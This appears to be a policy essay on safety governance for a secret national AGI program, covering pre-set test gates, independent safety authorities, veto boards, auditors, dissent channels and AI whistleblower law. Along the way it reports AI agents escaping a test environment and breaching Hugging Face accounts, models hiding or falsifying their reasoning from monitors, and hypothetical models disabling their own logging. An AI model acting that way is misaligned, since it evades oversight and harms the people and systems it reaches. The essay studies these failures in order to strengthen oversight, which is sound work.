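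The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause until there was independent oversight. Constantin reports that their letter described a pause in training, testing and tool use for the company's most capable models. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reported in late November that both companies had continued to develop more powerful systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI had lifted part of the pause or the pause had covered less than it seemed to.

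### Fears about models that stay inside

In November, more than two dozen people told Mills about the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

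Some of these sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's new safeguards rely heavily on software that monitors a model's reasoning, and if these sources are right, that method may be getting less reliable. It would have caught the agents in July because they wrote openly about what they were doing.

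All the sources for these claims are anonymous. The two companies employ thousands of people, so we can't infer from two dozen interviews what share of them agree, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed in its reply that its staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic's head of alignment research had already quoted, under his own name, a warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

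Incidents at other companies suggest that accidents like OpenAI's are not unique to its management. 凤凰网 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models left a test environment and attacked other computer systems without the company's knowledge. These disclosures don't cover xAI or the Chinese developers. A company that has disclosed no incidents may be safer than OpenAI, or it may just be less open about its incidents, like some of Edmondson's hospital units.

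### If the work had been secret

Outsiders repeatedly supplied information that OpenAI lacked or had not disclosed. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and the two companies confirmed the connection by comparing stolen credentials. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. According to Koch, OpenAI kept another incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

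In a classified program, the alert on July 19 would still have gone off, and staff could have read Hugging Face's announcement. But they might have needed permission to call the company, and Hugging Face might never have learned who had attacked it. The program could keep its monitoring software, its 30-minute rule and an internal version of the incident report. It could also give security clearances to reviewers from METR or another laboratory, much as Los Alamos sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. But those reviewers could not publish their findings, so nobody outside the program would know if it had ignored the findings or given the reviewers only one week of records.

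Most of the public pressure would disappear. Employees who showed reporters their emails could face prosecution, and three dismissed researchers could not publish a letter about their work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. But state officials would struggle to obtain classified records. The Senate is investigating OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). It could still hold closed hearings, but an ordinary member of Congress might not know what to ask.

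Even these public inquiries have had limited success. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI answered the first congressional request without releasing the logs lawmakers had asked for. Casar also criticized the narrow scope of the investigation. The subpoenas and letters show that officials were paying attention, but not yet that they can make a company change course.

Secrecy could also have prevented some of the harm. A classified laboratory would probably have kept its test computers physically separate from the internet, so the agents might never have reached Hugging Face. It would have had no product launch to delay, although its sponsors might have set their own deadline.

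A private company can lose some of these outside checks even if none of its work is classified. Mills reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Customers would then be unable to discover a model's faults, and the company would have no release to postpone. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been put on the market.

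## Protecting tests and the power to stop

OpenAI set the standard for the model it canceled, judged whether the model met it, and chose who would investigate its accident. A national AI program would do the same unless its founders gave some of this work to people who don't answer to the program's director. The founders could set the conditions for moving forward before anyone knows the test results, and create a safety authority with its own budget and the power to stop work. They could also have someone other than the developer assign and pay the auditors, and fund more than one alignment team.

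*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes versions of several of these features for a project run by the US government, without saying whether the government should start one. The proposal is based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on rules from other industries, rather than on any test of the design, so it is better evidence of what specialists consider sensible than of what would work.

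### Gates written before the results

A gate might forbid anyone to connect a model to the internet until it has completed 3,000 test runs without once trying to disable its monitoring. If the model would try this in 1 run out of 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the model doesn't recognize the tests. If the model tries even once, it fails under the written rule. Without the rule, a team with a deadline may decide that the instructions in that run were ambiguous and that 2,999 clean runs out of 3,000 are good enough.

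Hastings-Woodhouse would put gates before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each gate, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The people who want to proceed would bear the burden of proof, as they usually did at NASA before the night of the decision to launch Challenger.

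The best evidence for gates comes from Operation Warp Speed, where regulators kept the two-month rule even though the president wanted a vaccine before the election. But they knew from decades of experience when vaccine side effects appear. Someone writing a gate for a new AI model lacks that experience and may set a threshold that stops a harmless model or passes a dangerous one. The program therefore needs a way to change its gates. A reasonable rule would apply changes only to tests nobody has run yet and require approval from someone other than the director.

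A strict gate may also be impossible to pass. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulation, explains this in *Our History*.

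By the late 1960s companies were planning much larger reactors. In 1967 a task force reported to the AEC that if a cooling pipe broke in one of them and the emergency cooling failed, the core could melt and break through the containment building. Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested.

The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to study such accidents. According to an official NRC history, the AEC moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, a new design that its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal". The AEC's own regulatory staff and safety advisers complained, without success.

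In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model reactor core 9 inches long. They heated the core, let the cooling water escape, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out, and about 90 percent of it flowed away through the break. A real core was 144 inches long, and the model differed from a power plant in other ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what happens in such an accident.

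The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities wanted faster licenses and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. The AEC also published interim safety criteria before its new task force had finished studying the problem, though the criteria would force some plants to run at lower power. But news of the tests got out, critics called for all 11 operating plants to shut down, and the AEC decided to hold public hearings on a question it had hoped to settle quietly.

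The regulators were weak partly because they had little money. In 1969 they received $9 million, or 3.8 percent, of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. Their share had risen to 14 percent by 1974, when the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) still called them "weak and undernourished". They also had no research staff. An office on the development side managed their safety research, and contractors did most of it in the AEC's laboratories. A regulator who wanted an experiment therefore depended on an organization whose reactors the experiment might delay.

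In October 1974 Congress split the AEC into the NRC and an agency for energy research, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*. The Senate committee wanted the regulators to have their own researchers, with access to the developers' laboratories. It estimated that the whole reorganization would cost an extra $4 million a year, about 3 percent of the new regulator's planned budget.

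The split did not change everyone's habits. Nearly all of the NRC's staff were to come from the AEC's regulatory division. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, where about half of a reactor core melted in 1979, found that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing plants to put overall safety first. The commission's chapter *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" had survived. When a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could call it "generic" and license an individual plant without solving it. An AI program could similarly get a model through a gate by calling a failed test a general research problem.

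Besides a separate name and budget, an AI safety authority would therefore need its own computers and its own people to run tests, because a director who controls the only suitable computers can delay an unwelcome test. It should also recruit some staff who have never worked for the developers.

### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, amid growing concern about safety at the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Its experts inspect those sites, which makes it the closest existing model for reviewing a secret national project. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

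The board has little power to make anyone act. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the sites, a combination Congress had ended for civilian reactors. The Energy Department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. The board can also advise the president.

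Even this limited check can lapse without anyone abolishing it. The board needs three members for a quorum, but GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that only two seats were filled in August 2025, and that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 stops members from serving past their terms in most cases. Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025) reports that one member was left by late October. The Spokesman-Review warned that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose the power to issue formal safety recommendations. Its staff could continue inspecting, and Exchange Monitor reports that the departing chairman gave senior officials some of his authority, including the power to require reports from the department.

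Empty seats weaken an advisory board, which suits a leader who finds its advice inconvenient. But if the program needed the board's votes to pass a gate, empty seats would stop the program until the leader filled them. The leader might choose friends, so the rules about qualifications, Senate confirmation and party balance would matter more than they do now.

### A board that has to say yes

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of a larger model and particular uses of a model inside the project. Its members would be civilian experts who judge only technical safety, leaving diplomacy and military strategy to others. A simple majority could approve steps that are easy to reverse, while more dangerous steps would need a supermajority.

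To see the downside of requiring a supermajority, suppose each of five members independently approves a safe step with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3.

| Votes needed out of five | Safe steps approved | Unsafe steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 16% |
| 4 | 74% | 3% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% |

Requiring a fourth vote stops most of the unsafe steps that a simple majority would approve, but the board then refuses a quarter of the safe ones, at least the first time. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because members with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Finding members would also be hard if the project had already hired most of the experts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for them in government testing bodies and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

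The board would meet too rarely to catch a problem during a training run, so any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a single contact person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. A credible concern would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board would decide when to resume. The president could also order a halt.

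Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord. A supervisor can quickly inspect a crooked door, but checking a suspicion about an AI model may take days. A spy could also misuse the power to stop work. Requiring senior approval for any halt of more than an hour limits the damage, but it also means that a junior engineer can stop work for only an hour without that approval.

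The proposal adds two smaller teams. One would audit whether the project follows its rules and whether its safety methods work. The other would only estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each gate, because people who want to take a risk may be tempted to underestimate it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a 1983 National Research Council report on managing hazardous chemicals stopped short of recommending separate staffs for these jobs, since they might communicate less. The proposal addresses this with weekly meetings. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating such probabilities for AI, so the figures would deserve little trust, but a large gap between this team's estimate and the developers' would still give the board a good reason to ask questions.

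The Navy's SUBSAFE program is the best evidence that separate offices can halt work inside a secret organization. But its inspectors check welds and pipes against settled standards, which AI developers don't yet have.

### Auditors whom the developer doesn't choose

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. From 2028, each company must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

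The company still chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Auditors in Gujarat had the same reason before the experiment changed who assigned and paid them.

The audit also mainly checks whether the company has written, published and followed its own safety framework. A company that sets a weak threshold for dangerous abilities and follows it could pass. The auditor can't stop a release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, so publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

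The law covers only nongovernmental developers, so it would not apply to a federal laboratory. A national program would need its own rule, and its safety authority could adapt the Gujarat reform by assigning and paying the auditors itself. If a second team repeated a random fifth of the auditors' tests, an auditor who falsified five results would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one rechecked.

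Good auditors are scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Even fewer auditors will have security clearances, so the same few people might audit the program year after year and become friendly with its staff.

### More than one alignment team

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each alignment approach the project pursues, since nobody knows which will succeed. Teams would compare results regularly and could merge if one approach looked much better than the rest.

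Splitting a limited number of researchers among several approaches weakens each team, but it can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose one approach would have a 20 percent chance of working if every researcher worked on it, and dividing them among three unrelated approaches would give each a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one works would then be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

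The Manhattan Project benefited from parallel designs, and it could test whether a bomb worked. Alignment teams may not have such a test. If three teams all have bad methods and each has an independent 30 percent chance of fooling the evaluators, the chance that at least one bad method passes is 66 percent. So the program should let several teams propose methods, but a board or authority that none of them controls should decide whether a method is good enough to rely on.

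One team could also specialize in breaking the other teams' methods. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Anthropic's stress-testing team, which looks for ways the company's own alignment techniques could fail. Members of such a team would need to be rewarded for finding faults, since their success makes their colleagues' work look worse. They would also need different training data and tests from the other teams, or they might miss the same faults.

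### Four days before a demonstration

Suppose a national program has promised the president a demonstration on Friday of a new model managing part of a live power grid. On Monday an evaluator finds that the model switched off logging of its own actions in three of 400 test runs. A single such case is enough to fail the gate. The evaluator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the test software is at fault and a 20 percent chance that the model is evading oversight. Finding out which will take ten days and cost $20 million in idle computers and staff.

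Suppose that, if the model is evading oversight, there is a one in ten chance that it causes an accident on Friday. The overall risk is then 2 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if an accident would cost more than $1 billion. A major blackout could cost that much. The program could also avoid most of the risk by showing the president the model running a simulated grid on an isolated computer and connecting the model to the real grid later.

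If the safety staff answer to the program director, the evaluator tells the head of safety on Monday, and the director hears on Tuesday. He asks whether they are certain, and they can't say yes. He orders 100 more runs, and all are clean. If the true rate is three in 400, this would happen 47 percent of the time, so the new runs are very little evidence of safety, but they give him a reason to continue. A delay would embarrass him, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a blackout. The president never learns of the alarm. There is a 98 percent chance that nothing goes wrong on Friday, and then everyone will probably remember the alarm as false and worry less about the next one.

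With a separate authority, the test software sends the result to the authority and the director at the same time. The gate stays closed, and the director has to persuade people whose jobs don't depend on him. They approve the simulated demonstration and postpone the connection to the real grid. The president learns on Tuesday what has changed and why. Four times out of five, the investigation will find a software fault, and the program will have spent $20 million to learn that its model was working properly. After several such cases the authority could lose support, so it would have to improve unreliable tests as well as enforce their results.

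Suppose a live demonstration is planned for Friday. An advisory board with a right to see raw results might learn of a problem on Tuesday, meet on Wednesday if it has a quorum, and recommend a postponement on Thursday. The director has to answer, but perhaps not before Friday, so he could go ahead with an engineer stationed beside the off switch. The board can change the outcome if it is able to reach the president by Thursday evening. Otherwise, its advice will mostly be useful to investigators if something goes wrong.

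### Could a veto lose the race?

Six ten-day halts in a two-year program would take 60 days, or 8 percent of the time. A country with a year's lead would still be ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. The people building the system have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate intelligence unit track foreign progress.

Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that uncontrolled AI could be disastrous no matter which country built it, so finishing first would not necessarily be a victory. That is a good reply when the hazard is real, but it doesn't address false alarms, which only cause delay.

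A pause of unknown length would be much harder to accept. If nobody could write a convincing safety case for the next model, a strict board might stop the project for years. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and proposes that the United States tell China about the pause and seek an agreement to limit development, using technology that lets each side check the other's compliance. Without an agreement, a president who believed China was about to build AGI would probably try to overrule the board. A veto would therefore probably protect better against a hurried mistake than against a leader's decision to accept a known risk.

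### When the leader overrules the board

A leader who creates a safety board may later dismiss its members, cut its budget or ignore it. An American president could abolish a board created by executive order by issuing another order. Authority granted by Congress would be harder to remove, and the NRC survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. But a statute restrains a leader only where courts and legislators can act against his wishes, so it would not have helped Soviet geneticists in 1948.

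An elected leader may also have good reasons to accept a risk that technical experts would refuse, particularly in a war. The law could allow this but require the leader to sign a decision that names the hazard and send it to the board and a congressional committee before the work resumes. Khrushchev's office could hurry the crew at Baikonur by telephoning to ask when the missile would fly. Under this rule, a phone call would not be enough to restart the work, and the signed decision would show who had accepted the risk. In a classified program, though, only a few members of Congress might be allowed to read the decision.

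## Protecting dissent and incident reports under secrecy

A safety board can act only on hazards that someone reports to it. In an ordinary laboratory, an engineer whose managers ignore her warning can publish a paper, call a reporter, or ask a friend at another company whether he has seen the same problem. In a classified program, any of these could end her career or send her to prison. The program therefore has to build its own substitutes for journals, newspapers and outside colleagues, staffed by people with clearances. A suggestion box is a poor substitute because it does not get another expert to check her claim or put pressure on anyone to answer it.

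### From a first report to a decision

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national AGI project have a dissent channel that resolves disputes as well as recording them. Several federal agencies have dissent channels that work toward a decision, mostly agencies where the disputes are technical. Other agencies' channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection, and the leaders have little obligation to respond. The officials who handled Leo Szilard's petition about the atomic bomb likewise owed him no answer.

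The proposal's main model is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An engineer there who thinks a reactor is unsafe can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally made up of technical experts from outside the engineer's chain of command. A surrogate can present the case to keep the engineer anonymous, and the engineer can appeal the decision.

Suppose an engineer in a secret AI program notices that a model now abbreviates its written reasoning so heavily that the monitoring software misses parts of it. Her team leader thinks this is harmless. The engineer files a report with the program's safety authority, and the system sends a copy to an inspector general so that neither office can quietly drop it. The authority stores her name separately and gives her a surrogate. Her team leader may still guess who filed the report if only four people have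 seen the model's reasoning. The panel can make guessing harder by asking every team for the same records.

The panel has a fixed time to answer, perhaps two weeks. The program can't give the model access to a new system before then, since otherwise a director could defeat any objection by stalling. The panel explains its decision in writing. If the engineer still disagrees, she can appeal to the safety board, which doesn't report to the director.

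Her report also has to be protected from people it embarrasses, who might try to alter or delete it. A computer can turn any document into a short string of characters called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single letter. If each entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry, editing or deleting an old report creates a mismatch with the hash in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash to hide the change, so the inspector general should keep a daily copy of the latest hash.

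Two weeks is too long for some hazards. Since 1959 the US government has had a system called CRITIC for urgent intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified report that in its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message, and the National Security Agency (NSA) sent it to all recipients at once. A version for AI would let a warning skip the layers of managers who might hold it back, but the system would have to accept messages from contractors too.

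Some reports should be mandatory so that they don't depend on anyone's courage. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a predefined list. Teams would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to justify stopping the project. A routine report also protects its author, because everyone knows it was required.

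### How pilots report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has led people to report mistakes that could cost them their licenses. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

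The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in May 1975, and NASA took over running it in 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA knew people would be less likely to trust a program run by an agency that could punish them. NASA understood aviation but could not suspend a pilot's license. The FAA still funds the program and provides its legal protection.

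That protection is limited. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. NASA (2016) also quotes a separate regulation that stops the FAA from using the reports as evidence against anyone, except in accidents and crimes. The system therefore rewards people for reporting near misses before an accident happens.

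Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may call the reporter for details, and they can send an alert without any names to an organization that can fix the problem. In 2023, after one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather. The analysts return the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroy the original report. NASA says the system never revealed a reporter's identity in its first 1.4 million reports.

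The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. These numbers can't measure how often accidents or mistakes happen, and *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, which doesn't mean each flight became safer. Several people may also report the same event, and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to report.

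NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and the analysts have sometimes had too little money. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, the system's director said that funding had been flat since 1997 and that her staff fully processed only 20 percent of reports.

A secret AI program could likewise separate the people who receive reports from the people who punish mistakes. Individual airlines already run smaller versions closed to outsiders. According to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, these generally rest on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. But a pilot's report is one of about 100,000 a year, while an AI program might receive a few dozen, so removing the name would do less to hide who wrote it. A dissent channel also can't destroy its reports, because it owes dissenters an answer. It could keep each report permanently and give the dissenter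 the only proof of who wrote it, as NASA does with the strip. The surrogate would then pass messages between the dissenter and the panel.

### Legal protection for people with clearances

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but not those who work for intelligence agencies. If the NSA ran an AGI project, its staff would depend on separate rules.

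Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a director could classify a dispute over whether an AI model is safe enough as a policy disagreement. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after government lawyers disagreed that it met the definition. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

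Later rules forbid retaliation against intelligence employees and, since 2018, contractors, but victims can't sue under these rules and have to rely on inspectors general and their own agencies. Losing a clearance can also end a career without a formal dismissal. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

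Many people in a national project would work for contractors. A 2013 law, made permanent in 2016, protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it exempts the intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about the risks, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are more comfortable with the existing standard because courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Under either standard, an engineer who uses a dissent channel might not be protected, a question that the federal office responsible for whistleblowers calls "untested", according to Hastings-Woodhouse. Congress could settle it by naming the channel in the law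 that creates the project.

### Laws written for AI companies

Most employees of private AI companies have even less protection. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether federal law would have protected someone at OpenAI who had warned the government that a hacking test might escape onto the internet, because the danger was not obviously illegal.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It was referred to a committee the same day, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, explicitly including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House passed its defense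 bill in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a 50-to-46 vote, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). The two chambers still had separate versions in mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Congress has not required companies to report AI incidents either. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, would require this (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, although 11 had cleared committee that summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

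California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from punishing covered employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or internal compliance staff (Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*). Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on a model's training speed and happens to notice a danger might not be covered. Winshell blames late amendments for narrowing the protection (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

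Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. An employee could therefore receive monthly updates indefinitely without a decision.

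California's *SB 53* also sets a high threshold for danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most incidents that companies must report involve an actual injury or a risk on that scale. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it may not have qualified. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so most of these protections would probably not apply inside a federal project.

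New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred (Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). A short deadline has limited value if a developer doesn't know what its models have done. OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. Lawmakers removed the act's whistleblower protections before it was signed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's general employment law, unlike most states', protects more than reports of illegal conduct.

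The European Union requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected workers who report breaches of the AI law to their employer or the authorities, and in some cases to the public. Authorities normally have to respond within three months. But the AI law exempts systems used only for defense or national security, and the whistleblower rules don't override laws on classified information.

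| Law | Who can report, and to whom | Deadline | Remedy or penalty | Inside a classified US program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence rules | Employees and contractors, to inspectors general and then Congress | 14 days, then 7 | Review within government, no lawsuit | Yes, in an intelligence agency |
| 2013 contractor law | Contractors' employees, to managers, inspectors general or Congress | Normally 180 days to investigate | Reinstatement and back pay, or a lawsuit if the agency refuses | Yes, except in an intelligence agency |
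| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | AI workers, to managers, regulators or Congress | No deadline for incidents | Labor Department complaint, then a lawsuit | Unclear, even for contractors |
| SB 53 | Developers, to the state; covered employees, to managers or authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines up to $1 million; legal fees for employees who win in court | Mostly no |
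| RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Probably not |
| EU rules | Developers, to regulators; workers, to employers or authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | Fines up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; protection from retaliation | No |

A classified program would therefore escape most of the laws written specifically for AI.

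### What secrecy protects

Governments have good reasons to stop engineers from publishing their concerns. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone else build a model that does the same. An employee who sincerely believes the public should know about a hazard may misjudge what a foreign intelligence service could learn from the report, and nobody can take the report back once it is public.

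These are good arguments against informing the public, but they are much weaker against informing an inspector with a security clearance. California handles a similar conflict by letting companies remove sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A secret program could give the public a short summary and let cleared inspectors read the rest.

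Inspectors with clearances already examine nuclear weapons sites, but their board can only advise. Members of Congress can hold hearings and cut budgets, yet a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. A leader who learned that a model had defeated its monitoring software couldn't ask an expert without a clearance how serious it was. Congressional committees would need their own technical staff with access to the program. Outside reviewers could also supply that expertise, but the government can withdraw their clearances, so an agency that doesn't run the program should make that decision.

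Even then, the public would have to trust people it can't question. The program could publish how many reports it received, how many it answered late and how many led to a change. These counts would reveal little about its technology.

### Retaliation and how often people report

Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has sometimes happened even though most agencies forbid it. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of federal employees who thought others knew they had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The survey measured perceptions, and some respondents may have mistaken an ordinary bad review for retaliation, but even a mistaken account can discourage colleagues from reporting wrongdoing.

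The evidence from AI companies is mostly individual cases, including the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. When Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

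An employee can rarely prove why an employer fired her. Under SB 53, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A secret program could use the same rule if the judge or panel has clearance to see the evidence.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports received from AI employees. As with the error counts in Edmondson's hospital units, a small number of reports won't show that the companies are safe. It may only mean that few employees qualify for protection.

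A program could learn more by testing its own reporting channel. The State Department already holds drills in which staff try to deliver a practice CRITIC message in under ten minutes. An inspector general could similarly plant 20 harmless faults in the program's test records and count how many are reported. If engineers report 12, leaders will know that 40 percent went unnoticed or unreported, and interviews could then establish whether engineers missed those faults or saw them and kept quiet. The test would probably overstate how often real hazards are reported, because a mislabeled file is much easier to report than a flaw in the director's favorite model.
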